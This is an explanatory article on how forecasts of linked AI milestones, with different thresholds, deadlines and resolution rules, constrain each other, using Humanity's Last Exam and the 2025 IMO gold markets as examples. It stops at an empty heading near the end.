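# Linked forecasts of one AI milestone under different thresholds and dates

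## Questions about one milestone and how they differ

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event, in wording exact enough that readers can later agree on whether the event happened. People who follow artificial intelligence ask such questions about milestones, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or a certain score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems. They usually ask several questions about the same milestone, with different thresholds, dates, or rules about what counts. The answers to these linked questions can constrain each other. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance to a score of at least 90% by December can't sensibly give 20% to a score of at least 80% by the same date. Other pairs constrain each other more loosely or not at all, and telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary.

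### Questions and resolution rules

Every question has a written resolution rule, which sets out the conditions and sources used to decide whether it resolves Yes or No. Metaculus, a website where people enter probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, compares this rule to a legal contract. The question's page also has background material to help forecasters, but only the rule determines how the question resolves, even where the two conflict.

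Some questions resolve as neither Yes nor No. Metaculus staff resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. They annul it when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, or when an assumption behind the question no longer holds. Forecasters get no score in either case. This is a problem for linked questions because staff may annul one of a pair and resolve the other.

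### Prices and crowd forecasts as probabilities

On a prediction market, people trade contracts on the outcome. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain on average by buying at 25 cents and to lose by buying at 55. Two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, tell readers to interpret a price of 25 cents as a 25% chance. On Polymarket, an offer to buy Yes at 60 cents can be matched with an offer to buy No at 40 cents, because the two buyers together put up the $1 that one of them will collect. Polymarket usually displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, so offers of 34 and 40 cents appear as 37%. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, it displays the price of the last trade instead, even if that trade is old.

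The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2004 that little theory supported reading a prediction market price as a probability. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) supplied some. In its simplest model, the price equals the average belief among traders, provided that wealth is unrelated to belief and each trader's stake grows in proportion to the gap between belief and price. Under other attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over about ten percentage points, the price typically stayed within a point of the average. Manski's model produced the largest gaps between price and average belief, because in it every trader stakes everything. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer can get twice as many contracts as a seller with the same money, so the market balances only when sellers outnumber buyers two to one. The price is then the 67th percentile of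 beliefs instead of the average.

Few people bet like that, so the ordinary reading is fine for most purposes. But it is least reliable near 0 and 1, and a contract on a very hard AI threshold can easily trade at a few cents.

Forecasters on Metaculus give probabilities and don't place bets. On a yes/no question, they enter a number between 0.1% and 99.9%. On a question about a date or a quantity, they draw a curve showing how likely each value is. The site combines these into a community prediction based on the median, or middle, forecast, with recent forecasts counting for more. For a date, it reports a lower quartile, a median and an upper quartile. The crowd gives the event a 25% chance of happening before the first date, 50% before the second and 75% before the third. For example, one Metaculus forecast for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project" toward artificial general intelligence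 had a median of 19 February 2028 and quartiles of 10 July 2026 and July 2033. That forecast therefore contains three yes/no forecasts, each with its own deadline.

### Threshold, deadline and rule

An invented benchmark is scored from 0 to 100%. There are four questions about whether any model will score at least 80% or at least 90% by the end of year 1 or year 2, one for each pair of threshold and date. A forecaster imagines 20 equally likely ways the two years could go and counts those in which each question resolves Yes.

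| | By the end of year 1 | By the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| At least 90% | 3 of 20 (15%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The rows differ in threshold, the level of performance the question requires, and the columns differ in deadline. Questions can also differ in their resolution rule, which the table doesn't show. One version of "80% by the end of year 1" might accept a score that a company reports for its own model, while another accepts only the leaderboard run by the benchmark's makers. If the company announces 82% in December and the makers list the model in January, the first version resolves Yes and the second resolves No.

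With the rule held fixed, let T(k) be the arrival date of threshold k, the unknown date on which a model first scores k or more. A question with threshold k and deadline t has probability P(T(k) ≤ t), the chance that a model reaches the threshold on or before the deadline. In the table, P(T(80) ≤ year 2) is 70%.

This probability cannot rise as the threshold k rises. A model that scores 90% has also scored at least 80%, so T(80) can't be later than T(90), and if 90% is reached by the deadline, 80% is too. The probability also cannot fall as the deadline t moves later, because anything that has happened by the end of year 1 has also happened by the end of year 2. Both rules can be derived without any knowledge of AI. Both also allow ties. For example, if one new model raises the record from 75% to 92%, the two thresholds are reached on the same day.

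*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which tests AI forecasts for logical consistency, uses the term monotonicity for the way some quantities can move in only one direction over time. Running totals and records behave this way. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't go down, and the men's 100-metre world record can't go up. A question about the score a leaderboard shows on a particular day lacks that guarantee, because the maintainers can withdraw an entry.

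Real market prices often follow the ordering. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* reproduces a market on whether any Claude model would reach various scores by 30 June 2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. While the market was open, the 30% and 35% thresholds stood at 100%, the 45% threshold stood at 23%, and the 55% threshold traded at 4 cents.

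A forecast of a quantity covers many thresholds at once, much as a forecast of a date covers many deadlines. A 2025 question on Metaculus asked how high the top AI score on Humanity's Last Exam would be by the end of that year. The community prediction had a median of 64.6% and quartiles of 50.6% and 75.1%, which means a 75% chance of a score of at least 50.6%, a 50% chance of at least 64.6%, and a 25% chance of at least 75.1%. The prediction came from only 14 people and seems to have been too high. The top score on the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, one of the benchmark's makers, was still 38.3% on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026).

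### What "more aggressive" means

One question is more aggressive than another if it has a higher threshold and the same or an earlier deadline, or the same threshold and an earlier deadline. In symbols, (k′, t′) is more aggressive than (k, t) when k′ ≥ k, t′ ≤ t, and at least one of the inequalities is strict. In the invented family, "90% by the end of year 1" is more aggressive than each of the other three questions.

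The definition leaves some pairs unordered. "80% by the end of year 1" has the earlier deadline, but "90% by the end of year 2" has the higher threshold, so neither is more aggressive. The forecaster in the example gave them probabilities of 40% and 45%, and could swap them without breaking any rule of probability.

The definition of "more aggressive" depends only on thresholds and deadlines. One question is "stricter" than another, and the other "looser", if every outcome that resolves the first as Yes also resolves the second as Yes. When two questions share a resolution rule, the more aggressive one is always stricter, but this may not hold when their rules differ.

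### Two senses of "earlier"

An "earlier question" can mean one with an earlier deadline, which makes it more aggressive in time, or one that was posted earlier. The posting date alone doesn't make a question harder or easier. Two questions with the same threshold, deadline and rule should have the same probability today, even if one has been open for two years. Their displayed forecasts may still differ because some are old.

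The question on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, opened on 6 February 2026. Its early crowd forecast gave a 34% chance of a top score from 50% up to 55%, 45% for one from 55% up to 65%, 21% for one from 65% up to 75%, and 0% for anything higher. Any difference between those numbers and a market price from the following autumn would mostly reflect what had happened in AI in between.

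Platforms that update their averages still have this problem to some extent. Metaculus encourages people to revise their forecasts until a question closes and lets them withdraw, but it requires neither. The effect can be easy to spot on a date question. For example, the lower quartile of the forecast for a "Manhattan/Apollo project" was 10 July 2026. If a site still displayed that quartile after 10 July, with no project launched, a quarter of the crowd's probability would be on dates already past, probably because of old forecasts.

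### Conditional probability

Many comparisons between linked questions need the probability of one event given another, written P(A | B) and read "the probability of A given B". To find it by counting, keep only the cases in which B happens and ask in what share of them A happens too. In the invented family, a model reaches 80% by the end of year 1 in 8 of the 20 histories, and in 3 of those 8 a model has also reached 90% by then. So the probability of 90% given 80%, both by the end of year 1, is 3/8, or 37.5%. As a formula:

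P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The order of conditioning matters a great deal. All 3 histories with a score of 90% also contain a score of 80%, so the probability of 80% given 90% is 100%.

The same method works across deadlines. Let B be "80% by the end of year 1" and A be "90% by the end of year 2". Suppose A happens in 7 of the 8 histories where B does, and in 2 of the 12 where B doesn't. Then P(A | B) is 87.5% and P(A | not B) is about 17%. An early 80% shifts the forecast for 90% so much because both scores depend on the same pace of progress. The average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how often each condition holds, must equal the unconditional probability of A, which is 45% in the table: (8/20 × 7/8) + (12/20 × 2/12) = 9/20.

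Metaculus collects forecasts of this kind as conditional pairs. People forecast a "child" question twice, once assuming that a "parent" question resolves Yes and once assuming that it resolves No. If the parent asks whether it will rain today and the child asks whether it will rain tomorrow, rain today voids the "if No" forecast, and tomorrow's weather settles the "if Yes" forecast. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* also tests consistency by checking conditional forecasts against Bayes' rule, which requires P(A | B) × P(B) to equal P(B | A) × P(A), since each product is the probability that both events happen. In the example, each product is 7/20.

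### Why AI milestones come in families

A benchmark score can fall anywhere on a scale, with no obvious threshold to ask about, whereas an election has a winner, so one question about it is usually enough. The Mathematical Olympiad, for example, has bronze, silver and gold medals as well as a points total. Metaculus runs separate questions on a "weakly general" AI system and a more demanding "general" one.

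Exchanges now routinely produce such questions. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* is a contract template for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which rates models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The template has blanks for a rating (the threshold, any whole number from 0 to 10,000), a date (the deadline) and the models that count (part of the rule). These can be one named model, any model, only non-proprietary models, or models from a given company or country. Kalshi can list as many combinations as it likes and may change the rating levels when members suggest it.

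Platforms, and individual traders on them, then write their own versions of a question. Humanity's Last Exam has several for 2026 alone. Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026* summarises a Kalshi contract, and Mantic carries a copy of a market that a trader wrote for Manifold, a play-money site.

| Version | Threshold | Date | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, summarised by Octagon AI | 60% | Before 31 December 2026 | Any language model, verified from a Center for AI Safety web page |
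| Manifold, copied by Mantic | 85% | Before 1 January 2027 | Any fully automated system, verified by credible papers, preprints or independent evaluations |
| Good Judgment Open | Brackets from under 40% to 75% or more | About 5 p.m. Eastern time on 18 December 2026 | The Center for AI Safety's dashboard at that hour |
| Market copied by Accrue | 30%, 35%, 45% or 55% | By 30 June 2026 | Claude models on Scale AI's leaderboard |

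Seeing related questions side by side helps people keep their own forecasts consistent, and Metaculus offers question groups partly for that purpose. But it treats the questions in a group as independent. Forecasters can answer some and skip others, and the site computes a separate median for each question. The crowd's median probability for a score of 90% can therefore be higher than its median for 80%.

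## Why a stricter question sets a minimum for a looser one

If a crowd gives a score of 90% a higher probability than a score of 80% by the same date, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. The same goes for any pair of questions in which one is stricter than the other. Call the stricter question S and the looser one L. Since a Yes on S guarantees a Yes on L,

P(S) ≤ P(L)

The probability of S is therefore a minimum for L, and the probability of L is a maximum for S.

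To prove this, split the outcomes in which L resolves Yes into those where S does too and those where it doesn't. No outcome belongs to both groups, so their probabilities add up:

P(L) = P(S) + P(L without S)

The last term can't be negative, so P(L) is at least P(S). In the invented benchmark family, 8 histories reach a score of 80% by the end of year 1. Of these, 3 also reach 90% and 5 don't, so 40% = 15% + 25%.

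The gap between two linked probabilities is therefore also a forecast. In the market on Claude's score on Humanity's Last Exam, the prices of 23 cents for the 45% threshold and 4 cents for the 55% threshold imply a 19% chance that the best score will be at least 45% but below 55%. A forecaster who thinks 19% is too high or too low has a reason to question one of the prices, even though the stricter threshold correctly has the lower price.

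### A bet that cannot lose

A second proof uses market prices. Suppose a market wrongly prices S at $0.40 and L at $0.30. A trader buys Yes on L for $0.30 and No on S for $0.60, paying $0.90 in total.

| Outcome | Yes on L pays | No on S pays | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and L both resolve Yes | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |
| L resolves Yes, S resolves No | $1 | $1 | $1.10 |
| S and L both resolve No | $0 | $1 | $0.10 |

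The trader would lose everything if S resolved Yes and L resolved No, which can't happen because S implies L. In general, the two contracts cost 1 + P(L) − P(S), which is less than $1 exactly when S is more expensive than L.

When S is priced below L, the trader has no sure win. If S costs 30 cents and L costs 40, the same two contracts, Yes on L and No on S, cost $1.10, and the trader loses 10 cents unless L happens without S. The opposite trade, Yes on S and No on L, costs only $0.90, but it pays nothing if L happens without S.

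In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) give the example of a trader who buys Yes on a Republican winning the 2028 US presidential election and No on J. D. Vance winning it. They describe the payoff as a fixed $1, but it would be $2 if a Republican other than Vance won.

A trader can sometimes bet against an outcome without a No contract, by buying Yes on every alternative. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) defines arbitrage between two linked markets as a set of bets across both that guarantees at least one win and has a total price below the payout. In its example, one market is on which party will win a state and the other is on the winning margin. The trader can buy Yes on one party in the first market and Yes on every margin for the other party in the second. Similarly, someone who wants to bet against a score of 90%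 or more can buy Yes on every score bracket below 90%.

### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Frank Ramsey made the betting argument in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently in the following decade. In de Finetti's version, a person names a price for each contract. An opponent then decides whether to buy or sell at that price, and how much. The prices are coherent if no set of trades by the opponent would make the person lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book.

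De Finetti showed that prices are coherent only if they obey the rules of probability. The converse also holds. If prices obey the rules, any set of trades at those prices has an average gain of zero by the person's own probabilities, so none can be certain to lose.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone making the trade, so it holds even though forecasters don't have to bet and people who do bet face costs. A forecaster who gives S 40% and L 30% values a contract on S more than a contract on L, although the contract on L pays whenever the other does and sometimes when it doesn't. That is a mistake even if nobody trades against the forecaster. Ramsey considered betting an inexact way to measure belief, partly because an extra dollar matters less to some people than to others, and partly because some people like or dislike gambling. The proof by splitting L, however, doesn't involve money.

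### Fees and locked-up money

The objection is stronger for market prices, because traders correct those only when they can profit from doing so. Gebele and Matthes add an allowance to each price for fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and similar costs. The sure win then exists only if S costs more than L by more than the two allowances combined. If costs are 3 cents on each contract, the trader in the example keeps 4 cents of the 10, and if they are 5 cents, the trader keeps nothing.

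Traders may also have to wait for their money. Paying $0.90 for a certain $1 returns 11%, which is excellent over six months but only 2.7% a year over four years. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. No traded at around 96 cents for months. Buyers at that price would earn about 4.2% but have their money locked up for most of the year, so the price didn't necessarily mean traders saw a 4% chance of Yes. Some platforms now reduce this effect. Kalshi pays interest on the money behind open positions, and Polymarket introduced a 4% reward on some long-dated ones.

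In their model, a price is the probability multiplied by a discount that grows with the time to settlement. This can put linked prices in the wrong order even when traders' beliefs are coherent. For example, at 4% a year, an 88% chance of $1 in one year is worth 85 cents today, and a 90% chance of $1 in four years is worth 77 cents. The problem mostly goes away if the market on L settles as soon as the event happens. The trader then receives the guaranteed dollar by the deadline of S, apart from any delay in settlement. If S has happened by then, so has L, and Yes on L pays. If S has not happened, No on S pays.

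How quickly traders can get their money back seems to affect how closely prices fit the rules. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) studied Polymarket events with several possible outcomes, of which exactly one resolves Yes. Holders of No contracts on several outcomes can convert them into cash and Yes contracts on the remaining outcomes before the event is over, but Polymarket has no conversion in the other direction. In order books from April and May 2026, mispricings were much rarer in the direction that traders could convert. In a separate set of trades, on events listed by the end of 2025, they estimated a profit of $1.086 million from arbitrage with conversions and only $32,000 from buying a complete set of contracts and holding it until settlement.

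Two threshold questions can both resolve Yes, so this conversion doesn't apply to them. Traders have to wait for settlement, or sell once the stricter question is no longer priced above the looser one. A forecaster who sees a gap of a cent or two should therefore suspect trading costs before hidden information.

### How little the minimum can say

If the stricter question S has a probability of 5%, the inequality allows the looser question L any probability from 5% to 100%, however far apart their thresholds are. Suppose S requires a score of 95%. If L requires 94%, L is probably only a little more likely than S. If L requires 40% and the record is already 39%, L may be almost certain.

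The uncertain quantity is the conditional share, the probability that the stricter question (S) resolves Yes if the looser one (L) does. Since S implies L, this share is P(S) / P(L). If P(S) is 5%, a share of 50% makes P(L) 10%, and a share of 10% makes it 50%. Any share from 5% to 100% is logically possible, so a forecaster needs some knowledge of the milestone to choose one.

The bound is most useful when the stricter question (S) has a probability near 100% or the looser question (L) has one near 0%. If S is at 90%, L has to be between 90% and 100%. If L is at 5%, S has to be between 0% and 5%. Hard AI thresholds often have low probabilities, so they usually set weak minimums for easier ones.

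Changing one probability doesn't require changing the other, as long as the stricter question's probability (S) stays at or below the looser one's (L). If S rises from 5% to 20% while L stays at 60%, the forecasts remain coherent. The forecaster may have good reasons to raise L too, but those reasons come from beliefs about how AI progresses.

### A harder threshold with a later deadline

Sometimes there is no bound at all. Take "90% by the end of year 2" and "80% by the end of year 1". It is tempting to think that the higher threshold must set a minimum for the lower one, but its extra year breaks the implication. All four combinations of answers are possible:

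| Best score by the end of year 1 | Best score by the end of year 2 | 80% by year 1 | 90% by year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 93% | Yes | Yes |
| 82% | 86% | Yes | No |
| 75% | 93% | No | Yes |
| 75% | 86% | No | No |

The questions "80% by year 1" and "90% by year 2" can logically have any pair of probabilities, because neither outcome implies the other. A forecaster who expects no progress in year 1 and a breakthrough in year 2 could give the first question 1% and the second 95%. Someone who expects a quick rise to 85% and then a long stall could give the first 95% and the second 1%. The earlier bet also fails here, since a trader who buys Yes on the first question and No on the second loses both stakes if the score is 75% in year 1 and 93% in year 2.

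The same test works for any two questions. One probability limits the other if and only if at least one of the four combinations of answers is impossible.

### Bounds for "both" and "either"

Two questions that don't constrain each other still constrain a third question about whether both events, or at least one of them, will happen. For any events A and B:

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

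max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(P(A) + P(B), 1)

The rule for stricter and looser questions also puts one limit on the chance of "both A and B" and one on the chance of "either A or B". "Both" is stricter than A or B alone, so it can't be more likely than the less likely of the two. "Either" is looser than each of them, so it must be at least as likely as the more likely one.

The other two bounds come from counting. If A happens in 14 of 20 histories and B in 12, the counts add up to 26, which is 6 more than the number of histories. At least 6 histories must therefore contain both, so the probability of "both" is at least 30%. "Either" is most likely when A and B overlap as little as possible, and its probability is then the sum of their probabilities, capped at 100%.

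In the invented family, "80% by the end of year 1" has a probability of 40% and "90% by the end of year 2" has a probability of 45%. The formulas give a range of 0% to 40% for the probability of both events and 45% to 85% for at least one. The other forecasts in the family narrow these ranges. "90% by the end of year 1" has a probability of 15% and implies both events, so the probability of both is at least 15%. Either event implies "80% by the end of year 2", which has a probability of 70%, so the probability of at least one is at most 70%. Both events occur in 7 of the 20 histories (35%), and at least one occurs in 10 (50%).

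### Several linked questions at once

A question's probability must be at least the highest probability given to any stricter question and at most the lowest given to any looser one.

| Question | Stricter questions | Looser questions | Range allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% by the end of year 2 | 15%, 40%, 45% | None | 45% to 100% |
| 90% by the end of year 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% to 70% |
| 90% by the end of year 1 | None | 40%, 45%, 70% | 0% to 40% |

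Adding up the stricter probabilities would be wrong, because the same history can count towards several of them. The forecaster can raise the minimum for "80% by the end of year 2" from 45% to 50% by using the 50% chance of "either" from above, since "either" is also stricter than that question.

When stricter questions exclude each other, as score brackets do, the sum of their probabilities sets a minimum for the looser question. Good Judgment Open's early forecast for Humanity's Last Exam gave a 45% chance to a top score from 55% up to 65% and a 21% chance to one from 65% up to 75%. Either result would satisfy "at least 55%", and only one can happen, so the probability of "at least 55%" must be at least 66%.

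### Measuring the size of a violation

People and language models rarely give perfectly coherent probabilities, and a violation of one percentage point matters less than one of 30. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) measure a violation by the profit it would offer a trader. The fixed-price bet can't be used for this, because a trader could repeat it without limit and make an unlimited profit from even the smallest violation.

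They instead treat the forecasts as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, which adjusts prices as people trade. With a subsidy of $1, a trader who moves the price of a question from f to p earns log p − log f if it resolves Yes, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it resolves No, using natural logarithms. When the trader sets new prices for all the linked questions, the guaranteed profit is the total earned in the worst possible outcome. The arbitrage measure V is the largest guaranteed profit that any choice of prices can achieve, and it is zero for coherent forecasts.

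With S at 0.40 and L at 0.30, the trader does best by moving both prices to about 0.348.

| Outcome | Earned on S | Earned on L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and L both resolve Yes | −0.138 | +0.149 | 0.011 |
| L resolves Yes, S resolves No | +0.083 | +0.149 | 0.232 |
| S and L both resolve No | +0.083 | −0.072 | 0.011 |

The guaranteed profit is about 1.1 cents, much less than the 10 cents of the fixed-price bet, because the prices move against the trader. Paleka and colleagues derive a formula for two questions that ask the same thing in different words:

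V = −2 log(√(P(S) × P(L)) + √((1 − P(S)) × (1 − P(L))))

The formula gives 0.0111 here. It also works when a stricter question, S, is given a higher probability than a looser one, L, because the additional outcome, L without S, pays more than the other two and so doesn't lower the guarantee.

The researchers count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or more. They chose this cutoff to match a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency. The pair at 40% and 30% scores 0.011 and just fails, while a pair at 39% and 30% scores 0.009 and passes. A gap of the same size scores higher near 0% or 100%, so a stricter question at 6% and a looser one at 2% also score 0.011, although they are only four points apart.

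Paleka and colleagues use a second measure to test whether random error could explain the violation. They model a forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the future 400 times. A pair passes if the stricter question's probability is no higher than the looser one's. Otherwise, they divide the gap by a term for the expected noise, and the pair fails if the result exceeds 0.129. The pair at 40% and 30% scores 0.149 and fails again. The pair at 39% and 30% scores 0.134, so it fails this test after passing the first. Both cutoffs are conventions, so a pair this close to them doesn't deserve much weight either way.

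The rule for stricter and looser questions, which they call Consequence, is one of ten checks:

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability |
| Consequence | P(S) ≤ P(L) if S implies L |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| And | P(A and B) is within the bounds for "both" |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the bounds for "either" |
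| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

If A is the stricter question and B the looser one, But is the equation that proves the rule.

The paper tests several language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, which also wrote the linked questions. OpenAI's o1-mini failed Consequence on 27% of the pairs based on Metaculus and Manifold questions, and on 18% of those based on news articles. It failed Negation more often, on 58% and 52%. The lower failure rate on Consequence doesn't show that o1-mini understood implication better, because Consequence only requires two numbers to be in the right order, which can happen by luck, whereas Negation requires them to match.

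Passing Consequence is therefore weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would always pass it, along with Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. They would fail Cond, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not the 50% they answered.

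## How resolution rules can break the link

The probability of the stricter question is a minimum for that of the looser one only if a Yes on the stricter question guarantees a Yes on the looser one. Readers can't tell this from the titles, because each question resolves by its written rule. In 2025, for example, traders on several sites could bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Two AI systems reached the gold-medal score that July. One market then jumped to 93%, while another ended up trading at a tenth of a cent.

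### What Kalshi and Polymarket counted as gold

Contestants at the Olympiad solve six problems over two days, for up to 7 points each. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google each solved five, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), based on a Reuters report, described them as the first AI systems to cross the gold-medal threshold. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google's proofs. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's instead, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

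According to its summary, Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* would resolve Yes if an AI won the gold medal before 2026. But under the contract terms, *IMOAI*, it pays only if someone wins the IMO Grand Challenge or the grand prize of the AIMO Prize, two competitions for AI systems that are separate from the Olympiad.

Polymarket's rule for 2025 mixed the two readings. Its first sentence said the market would resolve Yes if any AI got a gold medal. It then named the same two competitions as the resolution source and added that a win in either would mean Yes. The rule didn't cover an AI that earned a gold-medal score without winning either competition, which happened in July. Struct, which lists Polymarket trades, shows the last ones at 0.1 cents for Yes and 99.9 cents for No. The market had 929 traders and about $1 million in volume, so these prices didn't come from a neglected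 market.

### The Grand Challenge's open-source demand

The IMO Grand Challenge is a proposal to build an AI that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The AI receives each problem in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and must return a proof that Lean can check within 10 minutes. It has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, like a human contestant, and can't use the internet. Its makers must also release it as open source before the first day of the Olympiad, in a form that others can easily reproduce.

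An early release makes it hard to adjust the system after seeing the problems, and it lets outsiders repeat the attempt. But it also makes the outcome depend on a business decision, because a company with a gold-level model can win only by giving the model away before the contest. OpenAI's gold-level model was experimental, and the company did not plan to release it for months. Google's was proprietary, and neither model used Lean.

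In the chat thread *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), Lean users agreed that Google's result didn't meet these conditions. One suggested that the committee could relax them now that the Olympiad had confirmed the score. Kunvar Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria afterwards. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the committee, wrote that the intent was "absolutely to demand" both open-source methods and proof-checking software.

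The Grand Challenge also gives no partial credit. In 2026 the boundary for gold was 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). One member of the British team reached it exactly, with four perfect solutions and a single point on another problem. An AI with the same answers would get 28 points under the Grand Challenge and would need a fifth perfect solution to win gold.

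The AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets launched in 2023, has conditions that partly contradict these. According to *About the Prize*, an AI must read the problems in the same form as human contestants and write human-readable solutions. The $5 million grand prize goes to the first model that performs at gold-medal standard in a competition the organisers have approved, so a model could win it without attempting the Olympiad's own problems. The developers must also have followed the prize's rules on public sharing, but only by the time of the award.

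There was also some doubt about who would announce a winner. The Grand Challenge describes its rules as "only a preliminary proposal". Kalshi named the Grand Challenge committee as a source, but in *Current status?*, a thread Lacker began in 2020, Buzzard had written in January 2023 that as far as he knew the committee wasn't active.

### Four rules on Manifold

The play-money site Manifold had at least four versions of the question. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was the most permissive about who owned the model. Any AI, public or private, qualified if reliable publications reported a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems by 20 August. The AI had to keep to the human time limits and work offline, with no earlier access to the problems. The July results met those terms.

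Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* required developers to have released the model, or described it in detail in a public paper, before the contest. After OpenAI and Google announced their results, the market's probability was 5%. Its traders were arguing about a paper that reported success using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with additional software. The model was public before the contest but the software wasn't, and the rule didn't specify whether the software had to be public too.

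Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that at least some people outside the developer could run the model. Its creator resolved it No on 29 July, citing tests by the evaluation project MathArena in which no public model came close to gold. A trader objected that a new paper had achieved gold with clever prompting. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. People who already know the answers can steer a model towards them, so the creator treated success after the contest as weak evidence. The creator promised to give Yes bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompts later earned those models gold or near-gold on the 2026 problems.

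The fourth market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve Yes if either Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The two AI researchers had disagreed about Olympiad gold since 2021, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) recorded forecasts of 8% from Christiano and at least 16% from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky called the open-source requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and limited his forecast to the technical capability.

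Traders still had to guess what the two forecasters would accept. Some thought a new model solving the 2024 problems should be enough, until Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Under the detailed criteria he published later, a company could mark its own proofs if its conclusion was defensible, but there would be no partial credit. The AI could generate many candidate proofs and choose one, but the company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano thought he would have said 10% instead of 8% if attempts on the 2025 problems had counted until the end of the year.

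This market rose from about 45% to 93% when OpenAI announced its result, although commenters disagreed about whether the announcement already met the terms of the bet. Even two copies of one question can end differently. Manifold had also run a version with cash prizes under the same title, which it resolved N/A in December 2024, seven months before the contest, while the play-money version stayed open.

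| Market | What counts | After the July 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | A win in the Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize | The results did not meet the terms |
| Polymarket, via Struct | Gold in the title, with the same two competitions as sources | Last trades at 0.1 cents |
| Manifold, reported result | Any AI, reported by 20 August | The results met the terms |
| Manifold, published model | Model released or described before the contest | 5% |
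| Manifold, accessible model | Outsiders could run the model | Resolved No |
| Manifold, two bettors | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | 93% |

### Capability and counting

A forecaster can separate what AI will be able to do from what the rule will accept. Let C be the event that an AI reaches the threshold by the deadline. If the question can resolve Yes only when C happens, then

P(Yes) = P(C) × P(it counts under the rule | C)

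This is the ordinary formula for conditional probability. Some rules also allow a Yes without C, as the AIMO route did on Kalshi, and the forecaster then has to add the probability of that outcome.

Different resolution rules can make a question about a lower threshold less likely to resolve yes than a question about a higher one. In the invented benchmark family, a model has a 70% chance of scoring at least 80% by the end of year 2, and a 45% chance of scoring at least 90%. That order could reverse if the question about 80% accepts only open-source models on the official leaderboard, while the question about 90% accepts any score a company announces.

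| Question | Chance of reaching the score | Chance that it counts | Chance of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80%, open-source only | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| At least 90%, any announced score | 45% | 95% | 43% |

The forecaster is right to give the easier score a lower probability than the harder one. With these numbers, this order is correct whenever the chance that a result counts on the first question is below about 61%.

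The sure win from the previous section also disappears. A trader who buys Yes on the first question for 28 cents and No on the second for 57 cents spends 85 cents, and loses all of it if a company announces 92% for a closed model and no open-source model reaches 80%. Read as probabilities, the prices imply a 43% chance that the second question resolves Yes and a 28% chance that the first does, so the chance of losing both bets is at least 15%.

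A similar case arose before the 2025 Olympiad, when a trader on the reported-result market noticed that money markets gave gold about a 30% chance while Manifold gave it 70%. Another trader guessed that the money markets were about an open-source AI. If a Yes on the money markets required the same capability as a Yes on Manifold, these prices imply a 43% chance (30/70) that a gold result would also count on the money markets. Someone who read only the titles would have mistaken the 40-point gap for disagreement about AI's mathematical ability.

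In early July, the reported-result market on Manifold stood at 38% and the published-model market at 12%. The ratio suggests that traders saw roughly a one-in-three chance that, if an AI won gold, its developers would already have published it. The 12% figure came from only nine traders, so it is a rough guide at best.

### The 2026 market

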